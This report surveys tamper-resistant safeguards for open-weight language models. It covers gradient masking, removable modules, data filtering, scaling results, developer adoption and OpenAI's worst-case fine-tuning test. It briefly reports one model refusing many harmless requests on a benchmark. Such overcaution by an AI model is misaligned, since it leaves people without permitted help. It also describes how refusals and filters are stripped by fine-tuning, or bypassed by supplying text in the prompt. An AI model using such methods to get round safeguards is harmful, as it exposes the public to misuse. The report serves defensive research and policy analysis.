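Shilov and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, call their version selective gradient masking. They reserve a few units in each layer. In one experiment, they reserved 1 of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units per layer. A classifier sorts the training text into three groups. Text clearly about the target subject updates only the reserved units. The reserved units are turned off for a sample of clearly harmless text, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. All remaining text,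 including whatever the classifier missed, updates the whole model. After training, the developer sets the reserved units to zero.

The method's advantage is that it can tolerate some labeling mistakes. Once the reserved units have begun to specialize, text on the target subject tends to update them even when it is unlabeled. The researchers showed this on a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabeled, and the finished model had learned about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from fewer than 1 million. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all 144 million tokens.

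In a more realistic test, they removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took 350 fine-tuning steps, the same as for a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. It took 325 steps after a narrower filter and 50 after RMU. The batches were very large, so 350 steps covered about 92 million tokens, equal to two thirds of the biology in the original training data. The main drawback was that the model needed 5 to 6% more training compute to reach the same general ability.

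In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) add small removable modules to each layer of a network, one per subject. For example, a batch of virology papers always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the network. Some ordinary batches also run with a randomly chosen module switched on, which trains the shared part to work with or without it. Deleting a module afterwards gives roughly the model that filtering that subject out of the training data would have produced. The team is mostly from AE Studio, with two co-authors at Anthropic.

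The researchers tested this method on an 800-million-parameter model with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. It matched filtering in both what it removed and what it kept, and it resisted malicious fine-tuning better than unlearning methods did. One training run can replace five filtered ones because a developer can switch the modules on or off in any combination. However, the tampering test was mild. It used about half a million tokens, and the researchers describe it as a model of a limited attacker.

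The method would let an open-weight developer publish the stripped model and serve the complete one to vetted users from its own computers, but it may be harder to get right than filtering. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) used similar masking to confine text that a model had memorized. The model did worse than an ordinary one even before anything was removed, and it became more sensitive to the removal as training went on. That study had a different target and followed Cloud and colleagues' older approach, which Shilov and colleagues also found more damaging than their own. Its results still show that localizing knowledge does not guarantee a clean removal.

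### Does resistance grow with model size?

The models in these experiments have at most 6.9 billion parameters, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion, so a developer needs to know whether the results get better or worse with scale. That depends on what researchers measure.

Before any tampering, filtering has a larger effect on larger models, because unfiltered models improve much more at the filtered subject as they grow than filtered models do. Rathi and Radford found this for models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and Roland and colleagues found it up to 5 billion for both filtering and removable modules. It also holds for protein language models, which predict the building blocks of proteins instead of words and which biologists use to study and design proteins. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering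 in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from growing larger as unfiltered ones did. For other proteins, they gained 99% as much.

A larger gap does not necessarily take longer to close. The table shows how much medical text Glarou and Jaggi found was needed to bring each model back to the level of an unfiltered one. The shares of pretraining are calculated from the roughly 20 tokens per parameter they used to pretrain the models.

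| Parameters | Filtering alone | Share of pretraining | Filtering plus suppression | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M tokens | 0.006% | 0.39M tokens | 0.017% |
| 224 million | 0.12M tokens | 0.003% | 0.47M tokens | 0.010% |
| 521 million | 0.12M tokens | 0.001% | 1.58M tokens | 0.015% |
| 1,030 million | 0.10M tokens | 0.0005% | 2.09M tokens | 0.010% |

With filtering alone, the amount of text the attack needed stayed almost flat while the models grew ninefold, so the attack became a much smaller fraction of the original training. With suppression, the amount rose more than fivefold and roughly kept pace with pretraining. This is the best evidence so far that a method can become more resistant with scale. But it comes from one team, one subject and one pretraining run for each model, and even the largest figure is only 0.01% of pretraining.

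Rathi and Radford also found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, for every method they tested. RMU weakened fastest as models grew. In protein models, Maiwald and colleagues found that the share rose with size. Experimental design explains part of the disagreement. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more pretraining text, whereas Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same 315 billion tokens, so any increase in the tokens needed for recovery also increased the share. That can't explain everything, because the number of tokens needed also rose with size in the protein models but stayed flat in Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models.

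An attacker's cost depends on the absolute amount of computing needed, regardless of what the developer spent. For Maiwald and colleagues' models, that amount rose from under 0.04 exaFLOPs for the two smallest to between 14 and 24 for the largest (an exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations). They still concluded that filtering is "not durable", because even the highest cost was less than 100 dollars.

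Token counts from different papers are not comparable. Undoing a document filter took about 0.1 million tokens in Glarou and Jaggi's largest model and 85 to 92 million in Shilov and colleagues' much smaller one. In O'Brien and colleagues' models, the filter had not been undone after 305 million tokens. The papers differ in the subject, the test of recovery and the strength of the attack, and Glarou and Jaggi chose the settings that restored each model fastest. A developer therefore can't assume that filtering will resist 300 million tokens in its own model. Comparisons within one paper are much more reliable because every method faces the same attack. Filtering beat the unlearning methods in each of these comparisons, by margins ranging from slight to more than tenfold.

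### Where filtering falls short

**Hazardous text in the prompt.** A model can use information that a user supplies, even if it never saw that information in training. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, and their filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking blocked this, so it complements filtering, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

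It is unclear how much this matters in practice. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage can also read it, so the model may add little. But open-weight models increasingly run with search tools that find passages automatically. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search better than novices, and suspect that a model without background knowledge would also search poorly. They know of no direct test of this in large models.

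Filtering pretraining data seems to work for keeping out facts but poorly for preventing harmful tendencies. Two teams filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into bad behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small set of documents, while a model can be rude or comply with harmful requests without learning anything specific. If they are right, filtering can't replace refusal training. At most, it can limit what a model reveals once its refusals are gone.

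**Cyber skills.** Biology suits filtering because its dangerous parts are specialized and a developer can give up some nearby knowledge. Hacking is harder to filter because it overlaps with programming and defensive security, which customers want. Casper and colleagues list the separation of offensive from defensive cyber ability as an open question. Roland and colleagues' cybersecurity module doesn't settle it. The module held knowledge from research papers, and they measured how well the model predicted such text, which doesn't show whether it could still find and exploit flaws in software. This gap matters because cyber is the area in which government testers have most clearly seen open-weight models catching up.

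Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering out a whole field of science builds a more durable safeguard than filtering out a niche topic within one. That may help to explain why filtering for gpt-oss proved ineffective, although OpenAI has published too little detail to tell. The effect can also be uneven. In the largest of the protein models, about 77% of the damage from one filter fell on one virus family, the retroviruses. The filter barely affected predictions of mutation effects for the family that includes influenza. An average score can therefore hide a gap where a developer most needs protection.

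### What only a large lab can add

Researchers can invent these methods without closed labs. Glarou and Jaggi work at EPFL, a Swiss university, and used at most five GPUs per model. O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on donated computing. Shilov and colleagues tested their method on models small enough for many universities to train.

The missing evidence is mostly about scale. Rathi and Radford studied medicine because they lacked the resources to train models capable enough for a test of dangerous abilities. Shilov and colleagues report that their models were too small for meaningful results on WMDP. A leading lab could train much larger models, one filtered and one unfiltered but otherwise identical, then attack both. It could also test the methods on mixture-of-experts models, a now common design in which only part of the network handles each token. Shilov and colleagues' experiments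 didn't cover these models. The lab would learn whether suppression steps keep gaining resistance beyond 1 billion parameters. It could also find out whether filtering leaks at scale before other developers build a training run around it.

Such a lab could also find side effects that standard benchmarks miss. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* removed a lot of harmless scientific text, and O'Brien and colleagues warn that this may affect a model in ways their tests did not capture. A company with many scientific customers would probably notice these effects.

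Good labels are also scarce. The WMDP questions and datasets cost over 200,000 dollars to produce, and they cover only a harmless proxy for hazardous knowledge. Labeling hazardous text itself requires specialists in biological or chemical weapons and secure ways to handle what they write. A closed lab's request filters and misuse monitoring should also help it decide what to remove from the training data.

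However, this advantage may shrink. Rathi and Radford found that filtering could still work with poor classifiers if the developer set them to remove more text and had enough pretraining compute. Shilov and colleagues designed their masking method to work even when some hazardous text is unlabeled. If these results hold in larger models, a modest classifier may be enough, and open-weight developers would depend less on a lab's experts.

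Sharing the labels would be difficult. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the text their filter removed, even though it concerned only proxy knowledge. A lab working with real hazards would have to withhold more, probably including its classifier's training examples. Other developers could still run the classifier on their own data, but they would struggle to check what it misses.

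## Have open-weight developers adopted published safety methods?

Open-weight developers have adopted several published safety methods, but hardly any of those meant to survive tampering. The best evidence is a survey by Casper and colleagues, who recorded which safeguards developers mentioned in the documentation for popular models. Their data end in October 2025. Two companies did a little more in the summer of 2026, mainly by testing models harder and briefly delaying the release of weights. Other safety methods have spread much further, which gives some idea of what persuades developers to adopt a method.

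### What developers reported in 2025

Casper and colleagues picked the ten organizations with the most all-time downloads on Hugging Face as of October 15, 2025, that had also released a foundation model (a general model that others build on) in 2025. They then took the most downloaded of these models from each, counting a model family once if a single document covered several sizes, as with Alibaba's Qwen3. The ten developers, which do not include Meta, may not have made the ten most popular models.

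They looked for five kinds of safeguard, all of which apply to open-weight models and are hard for a user to simply switch off:

- curating training data for safety, for example by removing hazardous text
- training the model to resist tampering, including methods for making it unlearn a subject
- testing the model after tampering with it
- staged deployment, which means widening access step by step before publishing the weights
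- provenance methods, such as watermarks built into the weights, which help outsiders work out where a model came from and how people have changed it

The grade for each safeguard depends on how much the developer wrote about it. The table gives the grades for data curation and tampering tests. No developer mentioned any of the other three safeguards.

| Model | Developer | Data curation for safety | Tests after tampering |
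|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | No mention | No mention |
| Gemma 3 | Google | 1–3 sentences | No mention |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | Paragraph | Dedicated paper |
| Nemotron-Nano | Nvidia | Paragraph | No mention |
| Granite 3.3 | IBM | Dedicated section | No mention |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | Paragraph | No mention |
| EXAONE-Deep | LG AI Research | No mention | No mention |
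| Llada-8B | GSAI-ML | No mention | No mention |
| GLM-4.5 | Z.ai | No mention | No mention |

Six of the ten developers mentioned data curation, but that overstates how many filter pretraining data. Casper and colleagues note that some of the longer descriptions are about safety fine-tuning later in training, which is much easier to undo. They also examined six image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. The developers of only two, FLUX and Alibaba's Wan, mentioned safety-related curation, and none mentioned the other safeguards. Because these models had a record of misuse, developers worried about their reputations had more reason than usual to mention any safeguards.

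The grades measure length, not quality. OpenAI wrote more about curation for gpt-oss than Alibaba or Google did for their models, but its researchers found that the filtering had no substantial effect.

### Three explanations for the gaps

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" does not mean a developer didn't use a method, and that their table is not a scorecard. They suggest the gaps may exist because developers don't use the methods widely, because developers use them without writing about it, or because effective methods don't exist yet.

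Whether a closed lab should fund this research depends partly on which explanation is right. If developers are ignoring methods that work, better research alone will change little. If they are using them without saying so, adoption is higher than it looks. If the methods aren't good enough, more research is needed, and the case for funding it is stronger.

Developers' reasons for not adopting published methods probably differ between safeguards. The lack of a good method is enough to explain why a developer would leave out tamper-resistant training. Outside testers have broken nearly every defense for finished models, and developers may have left those defenses out because they knew this. That doesn't justify leaving out tampering tests, because a developer can easily fine-tune its own model to remove its refusals, and doing so gives useful information even if no defense exists. Nine of the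 ten developers either didn't run such a test or didn't report it.

Of the possible reasons for the lack of reported adoption, unreported use probably explains the least. A company that had paid for a safeguard would usually want credit for it, although it might withhold a filter's details to avoid helping attackers.

The survey came too early to show much about the adoption of pretraining filters. O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, the strongest evidence that filtering resists tampering, in August 2025. By then the developers had released or nearly finished all ten models, so none of them could have used its method. OpenAI had already filtered out data on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons for GPT-4o in 2024, but a developer reading the public literature in early 2025 had little reason to think that a filter's protection would survive fine-tuning.

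### Inkling and GLM-5.3

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters, on July 15, 2026. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) covers safety-related curation in only one clause, which states that data processing may include filtering "to advance safety or other objectives". The company doesn't say which subjects it filtered or how much text it removed. On the survey's scale, this is the lowest grade above no mention. The card doesn't mention tamper-resistant training or provenance. The *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), for a smaller model released two weeks later, has the same wording.

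Thinking Machines reported more than most of the 2025 developers on the remaining two safeguards. It tested versions of both models with their refusals suppressed, and it set out a plan for staged releases. Under the plan, a model might go first to a limited group through a monitored service, then to customers who fine-tune it on the company's computers, and only later to everyone as weights. Thinking Machines says a model need not reach the last stage. However, Inkling's weights were available on the day of the announcement, while Inkling-Small began as a preview whose weights would follow after testing, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026).

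Z.ai, whose GLM-4.5 report mentioned none of the five safeguards in 2025, also tried a staged release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, it warned that the model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The company said it would therefore hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent that time on safety evaluation with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify them. The delay may have helped defenders a little, but it did nothing to protect the model from tampering after release.

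GLM-5.3 also shows why filtering might spread slowly even among willing developers. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model "uses the same base model as GLM-5.2" and that every improvement came from training after pretraining. DeepSeek had recently updated its V4 Flash model in much the same way. A developer that works this way can release several stronger models from one base model, but it cannot filter the pretraining data until it builds a new one. Each successor inherits any hazardous knowledge in the old base model. A filter published today could therefore take more than one release to reach users.

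Inkling and GLM-5.3 are only two of the year's major releases. The documentation for Meta's Muse Glimmer, Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4, Alibaba's Qwen3.8, Mistral Large 4 and Google's newer Gemma models has not been checked on these five points. Any of these developers may have described a filter or a tampering test, so two releases are not enough to conclude that no other developer has adopted such methods since 2025.

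Outside testers can't fill this gap because they see how a model behaves, not how its developer trained it. They have also done little testing so far. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the cloud company commissioned from the firm Superagent, claims to be the first public study of those three models' safety. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three, especially against automated attacks that adapt as they go. The study compared the models as released, so it doesn't show which of them would be hardest to tamper with.

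### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the clearest case of a safety method spreading from closed labs to open-weight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed accounts of it in 2022. Meta used it in 2023 to train the chat versions of Llama 2, and Alibaba used it for its first Qwen chat models later that year. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes the technique as well established and notes that open-source projects now release datasets, code and training recipes for improved versions. It adds that closed developers also frequently adopt techniques from open-weight models.

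Developers had reason to want this method even if they didn't care about safety, because customers want a model that answers questions and follows instructions, and training on human ratings produces one. Once a developer has collected ratings and built the training process, it can add harmful requests and reward refusals at little extra cost. Meta did this with Llama 2, adding safety to a training process it was going to build anyway. It trained two separate scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used both to train the chat model.

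Refusal training is now common among open-weight developers. In the comparison Thinking Machines published with Inkling, six open-weight models scored between 98.5% and 99.8% on StrongREJECT, a set of plainly harmful requests. Three closed models scored about the same, between 98.0% and 98.7%.

Open-weight models haven't matched closed ones on harder safety tests. On the adversarial part of FORTRESS, they ranged from 36.0% for DeepSeek V4 Pro to 78.0% for Inkling, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.4% and Claude Fable 5 scored 96.0%. Claude scored only 55.1% on the harmless requests in FORTRESS, where every other model scored at least 90%, which suggests that it turned away many legitimate users. But GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.1% on them, so a model can refuse adversarial requests fairly reliably without refusing many harmless ones. Thinking Machines chose the tests and ran or collected the scores itself,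 and its own model, Inkling, scored highest among the open-weight ones.

### What GLM-5.2 was willing to do

Developers share the training technique, but each decides what its model should refuse. SaferAI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, gave Z.ai's GLM-5.2 a set of offensive cyber tasks and dual-use biology tasks, and the model refused none of them. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it. These results are third-hand, from The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relied on TechCrunch's report of the evaluation.

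Government testers reached a similar but milder conclusion. CAISI (2026) called GLM-5.2's record on safeguards and security mixed, and found that the model would help users develop cyber exploits. In its full assessment, CAISI reported that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American reference models did. This implies that it blocked some, so the two evaluations' biology results differ somewhat, probably because they used different questions. CAISI also thought GLM-5.2 might resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated.

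GLM-5.2 had certainly gone through refusal training, since it scored 98.5% on StrongREJECT. Z.ai most likely trained it to refuse obviously harmful requests, but not to refuse professional work in security and biology. Legitimate researchers do much of that work, so some people would defend the choice. SaferAI's result alone doesn't show how many of the tasks Z.ai would consider harmful.

GLM-5.2 is a discouraging case for a closed lab considering funding tamper resistance. The model did not refuse those tasks, so a technique that makes refusals last would have added nothing. Filtering could still have helped by leaving the model with less knowledge, but only if Z.ai had decided that the knowledge was worth removing. Publishing a method does not by itself give developers a reason to treat a particular subject as dangerous.

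### Filters that run beside the model

Several open-weight developers also release a second, smaller model that reads requests and answers and flags the harmful ones. Meta published an early example, Llama Guard, in 2023. Casper and colleagues list Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, IBM's Granite Guardian and Nvidia's NemoGuard. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to make a set of classifiers called gpt-oss-safeguard. Thinking Machines didn't make its own, but advises businesses that use Inkling to run a tool such as Llama Guard alongside it.

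These filters make commercial sense. A bank or retailer that uses an open-weight model to serve customers wants to prevent embarrassing answers, and it can set the filter to match its own policy. The developer doesn't have to change its main model, so the model keeps its capabilities and the developer doesn't risk an expensive training run.

Companion filters don't hinder someone determined to misuse an open-weight model, because that person can download the weights and leave the filter out. Casper and colleagues excluded them from their survey for this reason, though they call the filters meaningful contributions. The filters do protect the customers of businesses that use open-weight models. But they are a weak example of closed labs helping open ones. Closed labs run similar classifiers around their own services, but Meta, an open-weight developer, published the filter that Thinking Machines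 recommends.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI ran a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible and measures the result. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the reasoning behind it. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. An attacker can modify that version, so refusal rates are weak evidence of what the weights make possible.

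The OpenAI team imagined an attacker who knew machine learning well, could collect data on a harmful subject and had a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not afford to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own reinforcement-learning tools.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks. They then trained it in two dangerous subjects. For biology, they let it browse the web during training and gave it public question sets, internal data, and laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another OpenAI model. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, hacking puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They held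 back the professional-level challenges for the final test.

The training made a clear difference in biology. The released gpt-oss scored zero on long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After training, it scored above human experts, who got about 20%. It was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one internal test and did worse on the others. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

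The training barely improved the models' performance in cybersecurity. Scores on the professional puzzles rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error. No model succeeded in any of the five simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attributed this to general weaknesses that extra hacking practice did not fix, such as managing time badly and abandoning good approaches too early. None of the other methods they tried raised performance by more than four percentage points.

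These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the best open-weight models of 2026 are far better at hacking. The test's design remains more relevant, but it has limits. OpenAI used simple tools and had little specialist data, with no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It also didn't try restoring the biology documents it had filtered out, which a well-funded attacker might do. These limits would make the true worst case worse than the measured one. OpenAI also didn't give rival open-weight models the same training, so it probably understated how dangerous those models could become and overstated how much gpt-oss added.

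Researchers on the same project found that filtering had not worked for gpt-oss. OpenAI had reused its GPT-4o filters and also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To check the effect of halving the datasets, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that cut. After removing the refusals from both, they found no substantial difference in biology ability. This is limited evidence against filtering, because halving a dataset leaves the other half for the model to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on their subject. The comparison was also between two separate models rather than two versions of one model that differed only in their data.

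Wallace and colleagues hoped that other groups releasing open-weight models would use their approach as guidance. They also wrote that continued safe releases would probably need new techniques, such as methods that prevent users from tuning a model toward certain tasks. OpenAI had not used any such method on gpt-oss.

### Did anyone copy the test?

Casper and colleagues knew of no leading open-weight model other than gpt-oss whose developer had reported this kind of test before release. In 2026, Thinking Machines became the second known developer to do so. The company cites the OpenAI paper in its account of how it assessed Inkling, says that it built on OpenAI's method, and credits OpenAI for "the framework for fine-tuning safety". This is direct evidence that an open-weight developer adopted a published safety method.

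Thinking Machines seems to have copied only part of OpenAI's method. It describes testing versions of Inkling with the refusals suppressed, but not the further training in biology and hacking that OpenAI carried out. It published its conclusion about Inkling's added risk, but not the scores behind it. In the spirit of OpenAI's recommendations, it also brought in an outside research group, FAR.AI, to test Inkling for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

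OpenAI's results suggest that how much the shorter version left out depends on the subject. In biology, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and adding web browsing, so a developer that only suppresses refusals would catch part of the increase. In cybersecurity, gpt-oss never refused the test questions, so removing refusals would have revealed nothing new. Extra training didn't reveal much there either, but a newer model with better general skills might respond differently. Casper and colleagues add that fine-tuning is only one form of tampering. Attackers can also merge models, prune them or train a new model on their outputs, and nobody has yet worked out which of these a developer needs to test.

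Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* invites work on how quickly a model's safeguards weaken as an attacker uses more time, data or effort. The company adopted a closed lab's method and is now offering to pay others to improve it, as should happen with a public good.

### Do methods spread when they are useful or cheap?

These cases fit the hypothesis that developers adopt a published safety method if it also makes their model more useful or takes very few resources to use. The table groups the methods by these two features.

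| Method | What the developer gains | What it costs | Known use by open-weight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | A model that follows instructions | Human ratings and extra training | Standard practice |
| Companion filters | Something business customers want | A small extra model | Meta, Alibaba, IBM, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Testing with refusals removed | Support for a release decision | Some fine-tuning | OpenAI, Thinking Machines |
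| Testing with added harmful training | Support for a release decision | Specialist data and much more computing | OpenAI |
| Short delay before publishing weights | Support for a release decision | Two weeks | Z.ai, Thinking Machines |
| Filtering pretraining data | Nothing customers notice | Little computing, some lost knowledge | Brief mentions, few details |
| Tamper-resistant training | Nothing customers notice | Lost ability in many versions | None of the ten surveyed in 2025 |

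Usefulness seems to matter more than price in whether developers adopt a safety method. Learning from human feedback was expensive (Meta collected more than a million human judgments for Llama 2), but it spread anyway because nobody could sell a good chatbot without something like it. Filtering takes little computing by comparison, so it should have spread faster if low cost were enough.

The testing methods fit the hypothesis less well. They don't make a model better, and customers don't ask for them. They give a company an argument for releasing the model, which is valuable if it expects criticism from governments or rivals. This may be a third reason to adopt a method, or just a kind of usefulness. Counting it as usefulness would make the hypothesis harder to disprove, because almost anything a company chooses to do can be called useful to it.

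Another explanation fits the table nearly as well: methods may spread when they work and have been public for long enough. Learning from human feedback had been public for years by the time it became standard, and it works as intended. Tamper-resistant training for finished models mostly doesn't work, so developers would have no reason to use it even if it cost nothing. Filtering works much better, but it had been in the literature for only about a year when Inkling appeared. These cases can't distinguish between the explanations, because the methods that were useful to developers were mostly also the old and effective ones.

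The sample is also tiny and not random. The successful methods are in the table because they are known to have succeeded. There must be other published safety methods that were cheap, useful and ignored, and a fair test would have to count them. The judgments in the middle two columns were made after the outcomes were known, which makes it easy to find a benefit for the methods that succeeded.

Thinking Machines is an unusual adopter too. Its founder, Mira Murati, was previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, and its main product, Tinker, is a fine-tuning service. That background would have made OpenAI's test easier to understand and cheaper to run than it would be for most developers. The company's example shows that a method published by a closed lab can reach an open-weight release, but it is much weaker evidence that Alibaba or DeepSeek would do the same.

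Rathi and Radford's token filtering offers a better chance to test whether developers adopt safety methods because they are useful in other ways. Besides resisting tampering, it made refusal training more precise, which a developer could value for commercial reasons alone. If the developers of the next base models adopt token filtering but not filters without this benefit, the case that usefulness drives adoption will be stronger. If they adopt both, adoption may have been mostly a matter of time.

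## Why might a developer decline a free safety method?

Published safety methods are free to read, but a developer who uses one has to pay for computing and staff time and accept any loss in the model's performance. Most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A company can therefore act in its own interests by turning down a method that would be good for the world.

### The adoption inequality

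A developer that considers only its own interests adopts a method when

customers + reputation + lower legal exposure + lower risk of a ban > compute + engineering time + lost ability + lost ease of customization

The left side is the private gain and the right side is the private cost. The earlier formula for harm prevented took each developer's chance of adoption, *a*, as given, and this inequality is one possible explanation of what determines *a*. Harm to outsiders affects the decision only if customers, journalists, courts or governments make the developer take it into account.

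Open release weakens most of the gains. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer who publishes weights can't monitor how people use the model or trace a particular misuse back to it. That is bad for safety, but it also protects the developer, who faces little legal exposure or damage to its reputation if nobody can link a crime to its model. The protection is incomplete, since journalists named Meta and Google when they reported on tools that strip safeguards.

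The risk of a ban is real, but developers share it. Governments that restricted open-weight models would probably restrict many developers at once, so one company's safeguards lower the risk for all of them. This creates another free-rider problem, in which each developer can hope that the others will behave well enough to keep regulators away.

A safety method's value to customers depends on the kind of tampering it prevents. A bank that fine-tunes a model on its own documents would rather not remove the model's refusals by accident, so preventing accidental damage has some commercial value. Resistance to deliberate attack has much less, because few paying customers plan to attack their own model. A weak method provides neither benefit. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods for making a model unlearn a subject.

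Compute is often the smallest expense. The best-studied filter used less than 1% of the computing power that went into training. Engineering can cost more, because a published filter rarely fits another company's data without changes. Casper and colleagues list as obstacles that web text comes in many languages, that whether a passage is harmful depends on its context, and that nobody knows whether larger models that learn more from each example need stricter filtering. A company whose training data is largely Chinese or Arabic would have to rebuild and retest a filter designed for English.

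Lost ability is harder to judge. Tse and colleagues write that filtering pretraining data protects models with "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks". The experiments roughly support this, but filtering does harm performance on neighboring subjects, such as ordinary biology when the filtered material is hazardous biology. Some of a developer's customers work in those subjects.

The developer also has to consider the risk that an unfamiliar method will ruin the whole training run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pretraining run costs 50 million dollars and the developer thinks a new filter has a 5% chance of ruining it. If the filter uses 1% of the run's compute, it costs 500,000 dollars to run, but the expected loss is 2.5 million dollars.

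### Why customization costs more with open weights

A closed lab loses little if its model is hard to modify, because its customers can modify it only through services the lab controls. But many people choose an open-weight model because they can change it. Tse and colleagues list some reasons to do so: adapting a model to a language with little training data, to a region, or to specialized work that a closed provider may not consider worth serving. They also mention security teams that adapt models to find software flaws and respond to attacks.

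*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws, describes the tradeoff such users make. They avoid a provider's usage charges, depend less on a few large companies, and can analyze private code that they couldn't send to an outside service. In exchange, they pay for computing, engineering, maintenance and testing. People who accept those costs to gain control will probably resent a safeguard that takes some of it away.

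Attackers and customers both fine-tune the weights on new data, so a safeguard that makes fine-tuning harder for attackers can make it harder for customers too. How much harder depends on the method. If the developer filters dangerous knowledge out of the training data, a hospital that wants a better billing assistant can still fine-tune the model as usual. But a virology laboratory that needs the filtered knowledge must teach it to the model again, at about the same cost as an attacker.

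Other designs restrict every user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes Deep-Lock as an emerging method that might encrypt a model's parameters so that only people with a key could modify it. Casper and colleagues discuss split deployment, in which the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server. The user's machine and the server must exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the hidden layers. Casper and colleagues consider such arrangements steps on the way to an open release, since users can't run the whole model themselves. These designs give developers more control by removing much of what draws people to open weights.

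Users can also switch easily, because a business that dislikes a safeguard in one free model can download another without breaking a contract. Hugging Face hosts thousands of models altered to remove refusals, which suggests that some users want fewer safeguards, though many of them have legitimate reasons. For a developer with many such users, the customers term in the inequality could be negative.

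### Tsoy's model of safety investment

Tsoy's formal model of a language-model provider and the competing firms it supplies describes private gain more exactly. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot to serve customers. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty, but the provider loses nothing directly.

The players move in this order:

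1. The provider decides how much safety data, *n*, to collect and train on.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much more safety data, *k*, to collect for its own version.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets prices.

Everyone tries to maximize profit and foresees how the others will respond later. Using the model cuts a firm's costs but adds the cost of accidents, so its cost per unit is

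cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

In this formula, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and *b* is the penalty for imperfect training. The number β sets how quickly accidents fall as safety data grows. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how well the provider's general data carries over to a firm's task. The provider's *n* starts at 1, which represents the model's safety before any extra work.

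Each firm has a target for total safety, *k_m*, beyond which more data costs more than it saves. It collects only what the provider has left undone:

k = max(0, k_m − n^ρ)

Suppose the target is 100 and ρ is 0.5. If the provider collects 2,500 examples, they count as 50, and each firm adds another 50. If the provider collects 10,000, they count as 100, and the firms add nothing. Up to that point, the provider's work saves the firms money but leaves their products as safe as before. Only examples beyond the first 10,000 make the products safer.

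The firms tend to spend more on safety than is best for the industry as a whole, because a firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can produce more, taking sales from its rivals. But more intense competition can also reduce total safety, because lower profits give the firms less reason to invest.

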